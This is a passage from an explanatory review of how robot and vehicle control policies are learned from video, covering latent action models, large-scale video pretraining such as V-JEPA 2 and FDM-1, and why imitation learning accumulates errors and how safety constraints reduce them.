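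The published rewards don't measure how often such mistakes would do harm. CoinRun gives ten points for reaching the coin, so a player scores zero whether it falls into the gap or stands still until time runs out. Testing the safety claim would require comparing the number of falls during alignment with the number during BCO's practice on the same level.

A simpler way to reduce the danger is to align the latent actions with labelled examples from a person. A system could learn the mapping by comparing its latent actions with logs from a human-driven test vehicle, without controlling the car. ILPO's original experiments didn't do this, but most later methods can.

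### Inferring the change from both frames

Schmidt and Jiang introduced Latent Action Policies (LAPO), and much of the later work builds on it. They found that ILPO collapsed almost immediately on several games in Procgen, a set of 16 video games with randomly generated levels. Edwards and colleagues had tested ILPO on single levels of one of these games. Across thousands of different-looking levels, a few latent actions could no longer describe all the changes.

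LAPO has an inverse model and a forward model. The inverse model takes the frames before and after a change and produces a latent action z, a list of numbers rather than one of a few fixed options. The forward model predicts the later frame from the earlier frame and z. Training adjusts both models together to reduce the prediction error, ‖predicted next frame − real next frame‖².

If z could hold unlimited information, the inverse model could copy the whole later frame into it and the forward model could copy the frame back out. LAPO prevents this by limiting how much information z can hold. The forward model already has the earlier frame, so the most efficient use of z is to describe only what changed. In a simple game, the shortest description of what changed is often the player's action.

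The remaining stages are similar to those of BCO. LAPO labels every pair of frames with a latent action and uses behaviour cloning to train a latent policy to predict these labels. A *decoder* then translates latent actions into real ones.

Schmidt and Jiang trained the decoder in two ways, with very different consequences for safety. In the online version, the system played the game and improved through reinforcement learning. It reached the expert's level on average within 4 million steps and beat the expert in 9 of the 16 games. Reinforcement learning from scratch reached 44% of the expert's level in the same number of steps. The result is strong, but 4 million steps is still a lot of trial and error. If each step carried a 1 in 10,000 risk of harm, there would be about 400 harmful events.

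The offline decoder learned from recorded examples that included actions, without playing the game. Fewer than 256 labelled steps were enough to match reinforcement learning from scratch. For a car that makes ten decisions a second, 256 steps would be about 26 seconds of logged driving, although real traffic would surely need more than a video game does. The offline decoder improved with more labels but levelled off below the online version. Schmidt and Jiang think it levelled off because it received only the latent action, not the situation, so it couldn't distinguish cases where the same latent action stood for different controls.

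"Learning to Act without Actions" also points out that LAPO encodes an action's visible effect at the time the effect appears. If a drug takes an hour to lower a patient's blood pressure, the latent action will seem to occur an hour after the doctor gave the drug. The paper suggests using models that cover longer stretches of time. Randomness is also a difficulty, because the inverse model may use the limited capacity of the latent action z to encode changes that nobody caused.

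Lachapelle (2025), in *On the Identifiability of Latent Action Policies*, proved that a version of LAPO with an added term in its training loss can recover suitable codes for actions under certain conditions. Real-world video often doesn't meet such conditions.

### When the background moves

In most early tests of latent actions, little moved except the agent. In a dashcam video, other cars pass, trees sway and the camera shakes. The forward model has to predict all of this, and the latent action z is its only source of information about the later frame, so z can encode this motion as well as the driver's actions. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) therefore warns that an accurate reconstruction of the next frame is weak evidence that a latent action describes control.

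*What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?* (Zhang, Pearce and colleagues, 2025) analyses a simplified linear version of these models and connects it to principal component analysis, a standard technique for finding the directions in which data vary most. Suppose that z can hold only one number, that steering accounts for 1 unit of variation in the image, and that passing traffic independently accounts for 4. Describing the traffic removes 4 of the 5 units of prediction error, while describing the steering removes only 1. Training will therefore make z describe the traffic, even though the driver doesn't control it.

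*Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026) proves a stronger result for linear models. If the background changes unpredictably, every solution that minimises the reconstruction error has latent actions that contain information about the next background. The forward model can't get that information from the earlier frame, so it has to come through the latent action z.

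They also looked for this leak in LAPA, a larger system that learns latent actions from robot videos. They gave its inverse model an earlier frame with one robot body and a later frame in which a different body had made the same movement. If z had contained only the movement, the forward model would have predicted the original robot in its new position. Instead, it produced an image much more like the other robot, so z also contained that robot's appearance.

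Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors*, measured the effect on control. They used four simulated bodies that walk, run or hop in front of moving videos, with a shaking camera and changing colours. LAPO did worse there than cloning the few available labelled examples. Limiting the size of z, which was supposed to make LAPO focus on actions, could worsen the results because background motion was sometimes easier to encode.

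A contaminated latent action is a problem for safety as well as performance. The latent policy may output an action that represents a change the car can't cause, such as a lorry passing on the left, and the decoder will still translate it into some movement of the controls.

### Labels, masks and better representations

Nikulin and colleagues first tried to improve LAPO without labels. Their version, LAOM, compares frames up to ten steps apart, makes z much larger, and predicts a compact summary of the next frame instead of every pixel. A simple linear model could then recover the true actions from z with about an eighth of LAPO's error. Control performance improved much less, at most doubling, because z still contained much irrelevant information, which the latent policy learned to imitate.

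Action labels helped more. Developers need a few labels for the decoder anyway, and Nikulin and colleagues used the same labels earlier, while the system was still learning its latent actions. Labeling 2.5% of the data raised performance by a factor of 4.2 on average, to a score of 0.44, where 1 is the score of a policy cloned from the full data set with every action included. They tuned the methods using the true actions, which a developer with only video would not have, so 0.44 is probably optimistic.

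Masks are an alternative that needs no action labels at this stage. *Segment to Focus* (Fechner, Adnan and colleagues, 2026) presents MaskLAM, in which an existing image model marks the pixels that belong to the agent. The forward model still receives the whole scene, but its loss counts errors only on the marked pixels, so encoding the background brings no benefit. On the same kind of walking and running tasks, this raised the average return from 8% of the expert's to 36%, or 38% with perfect masks from the simulator. A method that used 128,000 action labels reached 57%. On a set of robot-arm tasks, MaskLAM did better than the method with labels, and its decoder needed only about 2,000 labels to come close to its best performance.

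Masks work well when a fixed camera films a robot arm, but poorly for dashcam footage, in which the car hardly appears. Steering moves the whole view, so a loss that excluded the background would also exclude the effect of steering. The system has to filter out the independent movement of other traffic, and a few minutes of logged steering and pedal data would probably help it do this better than a mask.

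Xie, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Agent States for Latent Action Modeling*, tried to solve the problem without action labels or masks. Their method, Agent-State LAM, compresses each frame into a short description and trains that description to identify its own frame among nearby frames in the video. The exact position of a leg is more useful for this than a wall that looks the same in every frame. The method works best when the agent's movements are more distinctive than the background's.

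They also measured contamination directly, by freezing either the agent or the background and recording how much the latent action changed. The table shows the background's share of the total change and the average normalised return on the four tasks when the decoder had 32 labelled recordings.

| Method | Help while learning latent actions | Background's share | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
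| LAPO | None | 76% | 0.10 |
| LAOM | None | 40% | 0.18 |
| LAOM with labels | 128,000 action labels | 25% | 0.41 |
| MaskLAM | Masks of the agent | 19% | 0.21 |
| Agent-State LAM | Features from an existing image model | 9% | 0.37 |

MaskLAM was less affected by the background than LAOM with labels, but its return was only half as high, so less contamination does not always mean better control. Even the best methods had average returns of about 0.4, and none of the five methods got above 0.06 on the hardest task, a walking humanoid. Xie and colleagues also recovered actions more accurately on six sets of real robot videos, which is encouraging, but predicting actions in a recording is easier than controlling a robot.

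Other repairs use cameras at several angles, or optical flow, which estimates how each part of an image moves. According to Lee and colleagues, such methods can work because they push the system to give the same movement the same code whatever the background. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* adds paired interventions, which show what changes when only the agent acts differently. In a dangerous setting, someone would have to carry out those interventions safely. Optical flow was less effective in tests by Xie and colleagues. It raised LAOM's average return slightly but left the background's share at 44%, perhaps because moving backgrounds produce optical flow too.

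### What video cannot identify

Some of the ambiguity would remain even with a perfect model of the video. Nam, Jonnalagadda and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Actions from Factorized Transition Effects under Agent Ambiguity*, argue that different combinations of actions and outside causes can produce the same images. For example, a driver who steers slightly into a crosswind and a driver who holds the wheel still on a calm day both travel straight ahead, and the video may not show which is which. Their method sorts visible changes into reusable pieces, then uses 32 labelled recordings to connect these pieces with real actions.

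Alignment can also fail when a system carries a latent action from one situation to another. For example, a car that has learned "move half a metre left" on a dry road may have no safe way of doing it on ice. *Latent Action Policies from Suboptimal Data* tested this problem with a simulated arm that moves a cube. It took latent actions that were possible in one situation and searched for real actions that would have the same effect in another. In 73% of cases, the search found no close enough match. A more thorough search might have found some matches, but the figure suggests that a few alignment steps in one situation are little help in predicting what will happen in another.

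The reverse problem was even more common. For 95% of the sampled outcomes, the search found at least two substantially different action sequences that led to the same outcome. The latent action describes only the outcome, so it is the same for all of these sequences, even if one is much worse than another. In surgery, two grips might move tissue to the same place while one of them crushes it. If the damage isn't visible in the next few frames, both grips get the same latent action. The decoder can learn to choose the gentle one only if its labelled examples record how hard the surgeon pressed.

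## Learning from video at scale

Most of the methods described so far were developed on video games and simple simulations. Since 2022, developers have applied similar ideas to archives of up to millions of hours of video and tried some of the systems on real robots and on a car. These newer systems mostly learn what their controls do from recordings of people using them, whereas ILPO learned by trying the controls itself. Training still takes many hours of real interaction, but a person is in control, so there is little or no unguided exploration.

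### Labelling internet video

OpenAI's Video PreTraining (VPT), from 2022, followed the same steps as BCO but replaced random practice with human play. Contractors played Minecraft while software logged their key presses and mouse movements. An inverse dynamics model trained on these logs then labelled a much larger collection of gameplay videos. Standard Intelligence's *The First Fully General Computer Action Model*, a company announcement from February 2026, credits VPT as the first use of this method at scale. VPT's policy could use only six seconds of play, which is too short for most office or design work.

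The announcement introduces FDM-1, a model that operates a computer through its keyboard and mouse. Its training had three stages:

1. The company trained an inverse model on 40,000 hours of screen recordings in which contractors' key presses and mouse movements were known.
2. The inverse model labelled an archive of 11 million hours of screen recordings, about 275 hours for every hour that came with labels.
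3. The company trained FDM-1 on part of this archive to predict the next action from the frames and actions so far.

FDM stands for "forward dynamics model", which is confusing because the model predicts actions and is therefore a policy.

Screen recordings suit this approach because many actions have an obvious effect. If a "K" appears in a document, someone almost certainly pressed the K key. Other actions have a delayed effect. Copying text, for example, may change nothing on the screen until the user pastes it. LAPO would place such an action too late in the recording, but the inverse model for FDM-1 uses frames from before and after each action. It first labels the actions it is most confident about, then uses those labels to infer the harder ones.

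Standard Intelligence compared policies trained on the contractors' logs with policies trained on inferred labels. The policies trained on inferred labels were better at controlling the mouse and operating menus and buttons. They improved more slowly at typing, which the company attributes to errors in the labels.

The company tested FDM-1 on 80,000 virtual machines, which are computers simulated in software. It could save the complete state of one machine and copy it to thousands of others, so each attempt started from the same point. In one demonstration, FDM-1 searched for bugs in a mock banking app by trying to reach as many different states as possible. Using a mock app avoided the risk of moving real customers' money.

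### A drive around the block

According to the same announcement, FDM-1 also steered a real car around a block in San Francisco after further training on less than an hour of driving data. The car had a mode in which arrow keys controlled the steering, so driving it resembled the computer tasks the model had already learned.

An engineer at the company, posting on the forum Hacker News as nee1r, wrote that he had collected the data by driving around the area with the arrow keys for about 45 minutes. The model therefore learned what the keys did from his driving, without pressing them itself.

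The company measured how accurately the model predicted whether the driver pressed the left key, the right key or neither. FDM-1 started at 50% and improved with more data. A model with the same video encoder but no training on internet video started lower and improved more slowly. Both models received the same driving data, so this is good evidence that training on video of computer use helped FDM-1 learn more from it.

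The accuracy score is poor evidence about safety. Guessing at random among the three options would be right a third of the time. Drivers also press neither steering key for long stretches on a straight street, so a model could score quite well and still miss the turns. The options didn't include braking, which matters most when someone steps off the kerb. The results also include no count of collisions, near misses or moments when a person had to take over. In the same Hacker News discussion, one reader objected that the car in the video passed much too close to a pedestrian and suggested testing in a car park with a mannequin instead.

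A single harmless trip would be weak evidence of safety in any case. If the drive took five minutes at 30 decisions a second, it involved 9,000 decisions. By the earlier formula, that many decisions without harm would rule out a risk above about 1 in 3,000 per decision with 95% confidence. A car with a risk just below that would still be expected to cause harm about once every two minutes. In an interview summarised in TBPN Digest's *Standard Intelligence trains computer-use models on 30fps screen capture* (2026), Devansh Pandey of Standard Intelligence said that FDM-1 was not a general self-driving system and that nobody should trust it unsupervised.

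### Learning to predict before learning to act

*V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from Meta that never infers the actions in its video archive. In the first stage, the system learns to fill in missing parts of videos, which teaches it how things tend to move but not what anyone ought to do. The training set contains more than a million hours of video, mostly from YouTube, and much of it shows ordinary activity instead of experts at work.

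An encoder E turns a video into a large set of numbers called its representation. The training procedure removes patches from a full video y to leave a partial video x, and a second network P predicts the representation of the missing patches. The loss is the total absolute difference between the prediction and the target, counted only over the missing patches:

‖P(E(x)) − Ē(y)‖₁

The target comes from Ē, a slowly updated copy of E that training does not adjust directly. Without such a precaution, E could give every video the same representation, which would make the predictions perfect but useless.

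Because V-JEPA 2 predicts representations instead of pixels, it can ignore unpredictable details, such as the exact position of every leaf on a tree. This partly addresses the problem of moving backgrounds. But a passing lorry moves quite predictably, so the representation would probably still include it.

In the second stage, Assran and colleagues froze the encoder and trained a *world model*, which predicts what will happen next if the robot takes a proposed action. They used less than 62 hours of recordings from Droid, a public dataset of robot arms. Each action is the change in the gripper's position, angle and opening between two frames a quarter of a second apart. The world model learns to predict the encoder's representation of the next frame from the earlier frames and actions.

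The robot then needs a goal, which a person supplies as a photograph of the desired result. It chooses each action as follows:

1. It generates 800 random candidate actions and uses the world model to predict the result of each.
2. It compares each predicted representation with that of the goal photograph.
3. It generates new candidates near the best ones, going through ten rounds in total.
4. It carries out the action it has settled on, takes a new picture and starts again.

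The trial and error now takes place inside the world model, with about 8,000 simulated actions for each real one. Each real action takes 16 seconds, so a pick-and-place task of 18 actions takes about five minutes. That is too slow for driving a car, but with a robot arm the delay gives someone time to press the stop button between movements.

Errors in a world model's predictions can lead to errors in the plans based on them. In one check, the correct movement was 10 cm sideways, but the world model rated a movement of about 5 cm as best. The robot can correct such an error by moving again, but a surgeon can't undo a cut that is too deep. Assran and colleagues also limited each movement to about 13 cm, because larger movements were unusual in the training data and the predictions for them were less reliable. They set the limit to improve accuracy, but it also reduces how far one bad prediction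 can move the arm.

### Results in two laboratories

Assran and colleagues tested the system on robot arms in two laboratories that had not contributed to Droid, and they collected no training data there. The table compares the system with Octo, a policy that other researchers had trained on more than a million robot recordings. Assran and colleagues then trained Octo further on all of Droid by behaviour cloning. Each robot made ten attempts at each task.

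| Task | V-JEPA 2, laboratory 1 | V-JEPA 2, laboratory 2 | Octo, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 70% | 60% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 30% | 20% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 90% | 60% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 80% | 70% | 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | 80% | 50% | 10% |

V-JEPA 2 did at least as well as Octo on every task, although Octo had learned from far more robot data. The individual figures are rough because eight successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 44% to 97%. The small number of attempts may be why the robot in the first laboratory seemed better at picking up and placing a box than at simply grasping one.

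For the pick-and-place tasks, people gave the robot two intermediate photographs in addition to the goal image, one of the object in the gripper and one of it near its destination. The results also depended on the camera's position. The world model has to infer from the picture which way "left" is for the arm, which is ambiguous when the robot's base is out of view. Assran and colleagues tried several camera positions by hand until they found one that worked. This search probably took some extra runs on the real robots, which the 62 hours do not include.

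Those 62 hours contain roughly 800,000 recorded actions, more than the 500,000 random steps that BCO took on Ant. All of the Droid actions were real interactions, but they were safer than random steps because people collected them by teleoperation, moving the arm through a set of controls. The operators knew what the controls did and could see what was about to happen. The recordings include both successful and failed attempts. The failures are useful because a world model also needs to predict the results of bad actions, but they are mostly things like missed grasps and are seldom violent.

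Teleoperation carries some risk, because a tired operator can break things and somebody has to do the task with the robot before the robot has learned it. For a dangerous job, this is still usually much safer than random actions. Recording human drivers adds no new danger, because they would be driving anyway.

### Two hours of demonstrations

In *Video-Action Models for Data-Efficient Industrial Manipulation* (2026), Chisari, Charalambous and colleagues tested how few demonstrations a robot needs for a factory task. The study was a collaboration between BMW and the Swiss company mimic robotics. The main task was to pick soft foam covers out of a bin and place them in a row of slots, yellow side down.

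Their system, FLUX-mimic, starts from a model trained on millions of hours of general video. They trained it further on 296 hours of industrial recordings. Nearly 77 of those hours came from people doing the work by hand with cameras on their wrists and torso, and the other 219 came from robots under human control. At this stage the model learned only to predict video, even where the recordings included actions.

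They then trained the policy on demonstrations with actions. A smaller network reads the video model's internal features and produces the robot's movements. Training lowers the sum of two losses:

L = L_action + λ L_video

The first term measures errors in the predicted movements and the second measures errors in the predicted video. The weight λ was 1 in the standard version.

The table shows success rates over 40 attempts for different amounts of demonstration data. The single-task policy used an image model but no video training. π₀.₅ is a general robot policy that had already learned from many other robots, but not on industrial tasks.

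| Hours of demonstrations | FLUX-mimic | Single-task policy | π₀.₅ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 7.5% | 2.5% |
| 2 | 77.5% (31 of 40) | – | – |
| 8 | 95% | – | – |
| 32 | 92.5% | 70% | 82.5% |

FLUX-mimic did better with eight hours than either of the others did with 32. A robot that handles 1,000 covers fails about 225 times at a 77.5% success rate and about 50 times at 95%. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Can video footage teach factory robots new tricks faster?* (2026) points out that each failure may need someone to step in.

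However, the two-hour figure leaves out a good deal of real interaction. The video model had already trained on the entire industrial data set, including recordings of the four test tasks. That included all 32 hours of foam-cover demonstrations, with the actions removed, before the policy trained on two of those hours with the actions included. A factory that recorded only two hours would not have the other 30 hours of video to train on. MoveTheNeedle.news notes that it is still unknown how much practice the system would need for a job that was not in its training data.

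FLUX-mimic's advantage also depended on the robot. Across four tasks on arms with dexterous hands, it averaged 82.8%, against 52.6% for the single-task policies and 27.6% for π₀.₅. On a second robot with simple two-finger grippers, FLUX-mimic and π₀.₅ both averaged 60% over two tasks. Most of π₀.₅'s earlier training used grippers of that type, so experience with a similar robot may have helped about as much as all the video.

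### How much the video contributes

None of these results shows by itself that training on video caused the improvement. To test this, developers would have to train the same system twice with the same robot data, once with the video stage and once without. Chisari and colleagues did not run FLUX-mimic without video pretraining, and the policies they compared it with differed from it in several other ways.

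With the video term in the loss (λ = 1), the robot succeeded in 20 of 20 attempts at the foam-cover task. Without the term (λ = 0), it succeeded in 13. Both versions started from the same video model, so the result shows that it helps to keep predicting video while learning to act, but not how much the robot gained from the earlier millions of hours of video.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *V-JEPA Policy*, came closer to the needed comparison. They added two networks to a newer version of the V-JEPA encoder, one to predict future representations and one to produce actions. They compared a version in which both networks started from random values with one in which the prediction network had first trained on Droid videos and written instructions, without action labels. Both versions used the same demonstrations and later training.

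On a real two-armed robot, the video stage raised success from 11 to 15 out of 20 attempts at clearing a table, and from 7 to 17 out of 20 at putting a saucer in a rack. The first improvement could be luck, but the second probably was not. In a simulated test with altered lighting, camera angles and layouts, success rose from 79% to 91.5%. Nearly tripling the later training without the video stage raised success to only 82%, so the benefit did not come just from more training.

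The comparison has two limitations for this approach. First, someone had to operate a robot to make the videos, and training also used the robot's measured joint positions, which internet videos don't include. Second, both versions relied on an encoder that had already learned from large amounts of video, so the experiment measures the value of extra robot video, not of video as a whole. PRTS, a policy previously trained on robot actions, did better than either version, with 20 and 19 successes out of 20. Robot data with actions may still be better to learn from where there is plenty of it.

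Other results suggest that more human video helps, but with diminishing returns. Le Fil Robotique's *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) summarises a project that trained a model on 50,000 hours of first-person human video and then on robot data. Success in simulation rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the hours of human video, so each doubling adds about the same number of percentage points. Going from 25,000 to 50,000 hours helps about as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000. The videos came with detailed annotations of hand movements, which partly replace the missing actions.

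After the robot training, that model succeeded in 92% of attempts in familiar simulated scenes and 69% in altered ones. A second version, which learned from human and robot data together and also received goal images, succeeded in 93% and 85%. The robot data may explain the better performance in altered scenes, but the goal images could also have contributed. On a different benchmark, the first model succeeded in only 14% of attempts.

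The number of hours of training video is also a poor guide to performance when the methods differ. Assran and colleagues compared V-JEPA 2 with Cosmos, a video-generation model trained on 20 million hours of video. After further training on Droid, Cosmos never completed a pick-and-place task in the second laboratory, while V-JEPA 2 succeeded in 80% of attempts with the cup and 50% with the box. Part of the difference may come from Cosmos's smaller search, since it considered a tenth as many candidate actions as V-JEPA 2 and still took four minutes to choose each one.

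### Interaction budgets compared

The table compares the data behind the main results. "Hours watched" counts video used without recorded actions, including video whose actions the system inferred.

| System | Hours watched | Real interaction used in training | Who was in control | Result | Harm measured? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 | More than 1 million | Under 62 hours with robot arms | Human operators | Placed a cup in 80% of attempts and a box in 65% | No, only task success |
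| FDM-1 on computers | Part of an 11-million-hour archive | 40,000 hours of labelled computer use | Contractors | Completed design and website tasks | No, and the tests ran on copied machines |
| FDM-1 in a car | The same | The same, plus about 45 minutes of driving | An engineer | Steered around a block | No, only key-press accuracy |
| FLUX-mimic | Millions, plus 296 hours of industrial video | 219 hours with robots, of which 2 hours with actions taught the foam-cover task | Human operators | Placed foam covers in 31 of 40 attempts | No, only task success |

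A new task can require little data once the earlier training is done. RoboPapers' *Causal Video Models Are Data-Efficient Robot Policy Learners* reports as little as 20 hours for a system from Rhoda AI that is first trained on hundreds of years of video. But the most quoted number is usually the amount of data for the last stage, which can be a small fraction of the total. For FLUX-mimic, operators spent more than 100 hours controlling the robots for every hour counted in the headline result.

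More important for safety, none of the systems in the table explored a real machine at random during training. They used demonstrations in place of ILPO's alignment steps, which is possible whenever a person can operate the same machine and record the controls.

Learned policies must eventually take control, and in these studies they did so during the tests. Chisari and colleagues compared three methods at six data budgets with 40 attempts each, for a total of 720 attempts by policies of very uneven quality. With one hour of demonstrations, FLUX-mimic failed 22 of its 40 attempts and π₀.₅ failed 39. This was a good way to find out how many demonstrations were enough, because a failure meant only a misplaced piece of foam. A hospital could not use the same approach to find out how many recorded operations a robot needs, because undertrained robots would fail on patients.

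## How policies learned by watching go wrong

More demonstrations fix some of an undertrained robot's failures, but others persist even when the policy predicts the expert's actions almost perfectly. A policy's actions affect what it sees next, so it can end up in situations that no expert recorded. It may also have copied the wrong thing, or something the robot's body can't do.

### Small errors that accumulate

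Suppose a car driven by a cloned policy drifts 20 cm to the left. Its view of the lane now differs slightly from those in the recordings, so the policy's next prediction is slightly worse, and the car may drift further until it reaches a position that no recorded driver was in. This mismatch between the situations in the training data and those the policy encounters when it acts is called *distribution shift*.

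*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) calculates how badly a learned policy can perform. It considers a task of T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and a policy that chooses a different action from the expert on a fraction ε of the steps in the expert's own runs.

1. On an average step, the chance that the policy makes its first mistake is at most ε.
2. After that mistake, it may be in situations that it knows nothing about, where every remaining step costs the full 1. At most T steps remain.
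3. Each step therefore adds at most ε × T to the expected cost, and all T steps together add at most T²ε.

With T = 100 and an error rate of 1%, the bound is 100, the worst possible cost. How close a policy comes to that depends on when its mistakes happen. If the chance of a mistake is 1% on every step and the first mistake ruins the rest of the run, the expected cost is about 37. A policy that is always wrong on the first step and right on the other 99 also has an error rate of 1%, but it can cost the full 100. A policy with this fault predicts recorded actions well but does worse the longer it runs.

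Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a repair called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation":

1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Run the policy and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert which action would have been right in each of them.
4. Add the answers to the data, train again on everything and repeat.

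The training data now include examples of what a driver would do when the car has drifted 20 cm off centre. After enough rounds, the extra cost of the best policy is at most about uTε, plus a constant. Here ε is the error rate in the situations the learner itself reaches, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is around 1 and the bound in the example falls from 100 to the order of 1. If the mistake is irreversible, u can be as large as T and the bound is 100 again, so DAgger's guarantee has the same weakness as BCO*'s.

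DAgger also requires a half-trained policy to act. Ross and colleagues tested it in a racing game and in Super Mario Bros., where a crash does no harm. They warn that the first few policies may make many more mistakes, and they allow the expert to control some steps in early rounds. On a real road, someone would have to be ready to take over.

### When the errors grow

The T²ε bound long served as an argument against relying on behaviour cloning alone. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed that this quadratic growth in T isn't inevitable by analysing whole runs instead of single steps.

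For example, suppose training has to choose among 20,000 candidate policies, one of which is the expert's, and the expert always does the same thing in the same situation. A candidate that would depart from the expert at some point in 2% of runs has a 0.98¹⁰⁰⁰ chance, or about two in a billion, of agreeing with the expert throughout 1,000 demonstrations. It is very unlikely that any such candidate would match every demonstration, whether a run lasts 100 steps or 10,000.

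More generally, the expected loss of reward is at most proportional to R log|Π| / n, where R is the largest possible total reward, |Π| is the number of candidate policies and n is the number of demonstrations. If each of the T steps can earn up to 1, R equals T, so this bound grows in proportion to T instead of T².

This result requires the expert's policy to be among the candidates, the learner to use the same policy at every step, and training to use the logarithmic loss, −log π(a|s). If the expert sometimes acts at random, quadratic growth can return. In tests on a simulated walking figure and an Atari game, the share of total reward lost did not increase with longer runs. Foster and colleagues still think that behaviour cloning is probably unstable in some practical uses, and that current theory is too coarse to explain why.

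In the experiments in *To Distill or Decide?* (2025), the learner had less information than the expert, so no policy available to it could match the expert's. Behaviour cloning's loss depended strongly on the length of the run, while DAgger's depended on it less. This suggests that the mismatch between learner and expert may matter more than a shortage of demonstrations.

Noise in the labels can also restore the dependence on the length of the run. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) gives an example in which random errors in the expert's labels hide much of the difference between two policies, and hide more of it as runs get longer. An inverse dynamics model also makes errors when it infers actions from video, although these are usually less random.

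Imitation is harder still when actions are continuous. A policy that chooses among three keys can match the expert exactly, but one that outputs a steering angle will nearly always be off by a fraction of a degree. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that the error can grow exponentially with the length of the run, even if the expert acts smoothly and the system naturally damps out disturbances. If a deviation grew by 10% a step, 1 mm would become about 14 metres after 100 steps.

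The proof uses two possible systems, each with its own expert. Each expert's policy keeps its own system stable but would destabilise the other, and the learner can't determine from the recordings which system it is in. Doing nothing would keep either system stable, but it would not imitate the expert. Any smooth policy that imitates the expert well therefore risks making small errors grow in one of the two systems. In a simulated version, doing nothing and acting at random both led to smaller errors than any of the learned policies.

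This worst-case result shows that such systems exist, but it doesn't show that a car is one of them, and the walking figure in the tests by Foster and colleagues also had continuous actions. Behaviour cloning can avoid the problem if the expert's data are varied enough. For stable systems, more complex policies may also help, such as those that use *action chunking*, in which the policy outputs several actions before it uses a new observation.

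*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proved that sufficiently long chunks prevent errors from growing exponentially in systems that are stable without feedback from the policy. A robot arm whose motors pull it towards a commanded position is roughly of this kind. A car isn't, because holding the steering wheel one degree off will take it out of its lane. Chunks also delay reactions. At ten actions a second, a chunk of eight lasts 0.8 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 11 metres.

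Chunking may not be necessary to reduce accumulated error. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) proves that a policy that acts on old observations gets the same theoretical reduction. In the experiments in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026), accumulated error had a large effect only with the smallest data set, which had 100 demonstrations. Above 200 demonstrations, adding more changed the best chunk length only modestly. Accumulated error may therefore be a smaller problem in many practical tasks than the worst-case theory suggests.

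Training can also concentrate on the steps where errors matter most. In *Where Small Mistakes Matter*, Ciftci, Kang and colleagues (2026) trained a second policy to make the robot fail by adding small disturbances to its actions. A recorded situation gets a high score if the worst small disturbance there makes failure much more likely. When a robot picked up a hammer, the score peaked just before the grasp, while the gripper was lining up with the handle. Giving high-scoring situations more weight in training improved the robot's success rate. Because the second policy learns by causing failures, it would have to learn in a simulator if the task were dangerous.

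### Dangers that experts avoid

More skilled experts get into danger less often, so their recordings contain less information about it. Recordings of good drivers give a policy few examples of recovery and no evidence that driving off a cliff is worse than touching a kerb. Developers can detect this gap before any trial by counting the near misses and corrections in the recordings.

Developers who can make new recordings can disturb the expert on purpose. On a test track, for example, software could add small random changes to a driver's steering while recording the steering the driver intended. The car would wander slightly, and the recordings would show how the driver brings it back. Zhang and colleagues proved that such noise prevents error from growing exponentially, provided the expert can recover from small disturbances. On a simulated running task, their method did about as well as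 methods that require repeated input from the expert, without needing any after training had begun. But developers can't add disturbances to existing recordings, and they shouldn't do so during dangerous tasks such as surgery.

In *Learning Self-Correctable Policies and Value Functions from Demonstrations with Negative Sampling*, Luo, Xu and Ma (2019) created artificial examples of situations missing from the expert's recordings. They assume that a situation just off the expert's path is probably worse, since otherwise the expert would have gone there. Their method estimates how good each situation is, then subtracts a penalty that grows with its distance from the nearest recorded one. Suppose the centre of a lane has a value of 10 and the penalty is 2 per metre. A car half a metre off centre has a value of 9, so the policy favours an action that it predicts will return the car to the centre.

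Luo and colleagues' method corrected some of the mistakes of behaviour cloning on three simulated robot tasks without any further interaction. It works only if some action leads back to the expert's path, so it can't help a robot that has fallen off a cliff, an example they give themselves. It also assumes that situations missing from the recordings are worse than those in them, which can be wrong. An empty lay-by might be the best place for a car with a failing engine, even if no driver in the recordings used it.

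Real examples of bad behaviour are more informative. *Discriminative Barrier Functions for Safe Adversarial Imitation Learning from Observation* (Vishwakarma, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier method, SafeDICE, that learns offline from ordinary demonstrations and others that people have labelled undesirable. SafeDICE needs recorded actions in both sets, so it can't use most footage of accidents.

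Their own method learns a safety boundary from state-only recordings. It trains a function h(s) to be positive in safe situations and negative in unsafe ones, and to satisfy this condition whenever the situation changes from s to s′:

h(s′) − h(s) ≥ −α(h(s))

The function α sets how quickly the system may approach the boundary. For example, let h be the distance to a wall in metres and let α(h) = 0.1h. A robot 10 metres from the wall may get at most 1 metre closer in one step, and a robot 1 metre away may get only 10 cm closer.

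In a simulated maze with a small car, the method reduced collisions during learning. The boundary also worked with a wall that was absent from training, and a real robot avoided obstacles in new arrangements. But the method has to run the learner during training, and it treats every situation the learner visits as unsafe, which is crude because many are harmless, especially once the learner has improved. In a dangerous setting, developers would have to run this part of the training in simulation or use recorded failures in place of the learner's own runs.

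### Copying the wrong cue

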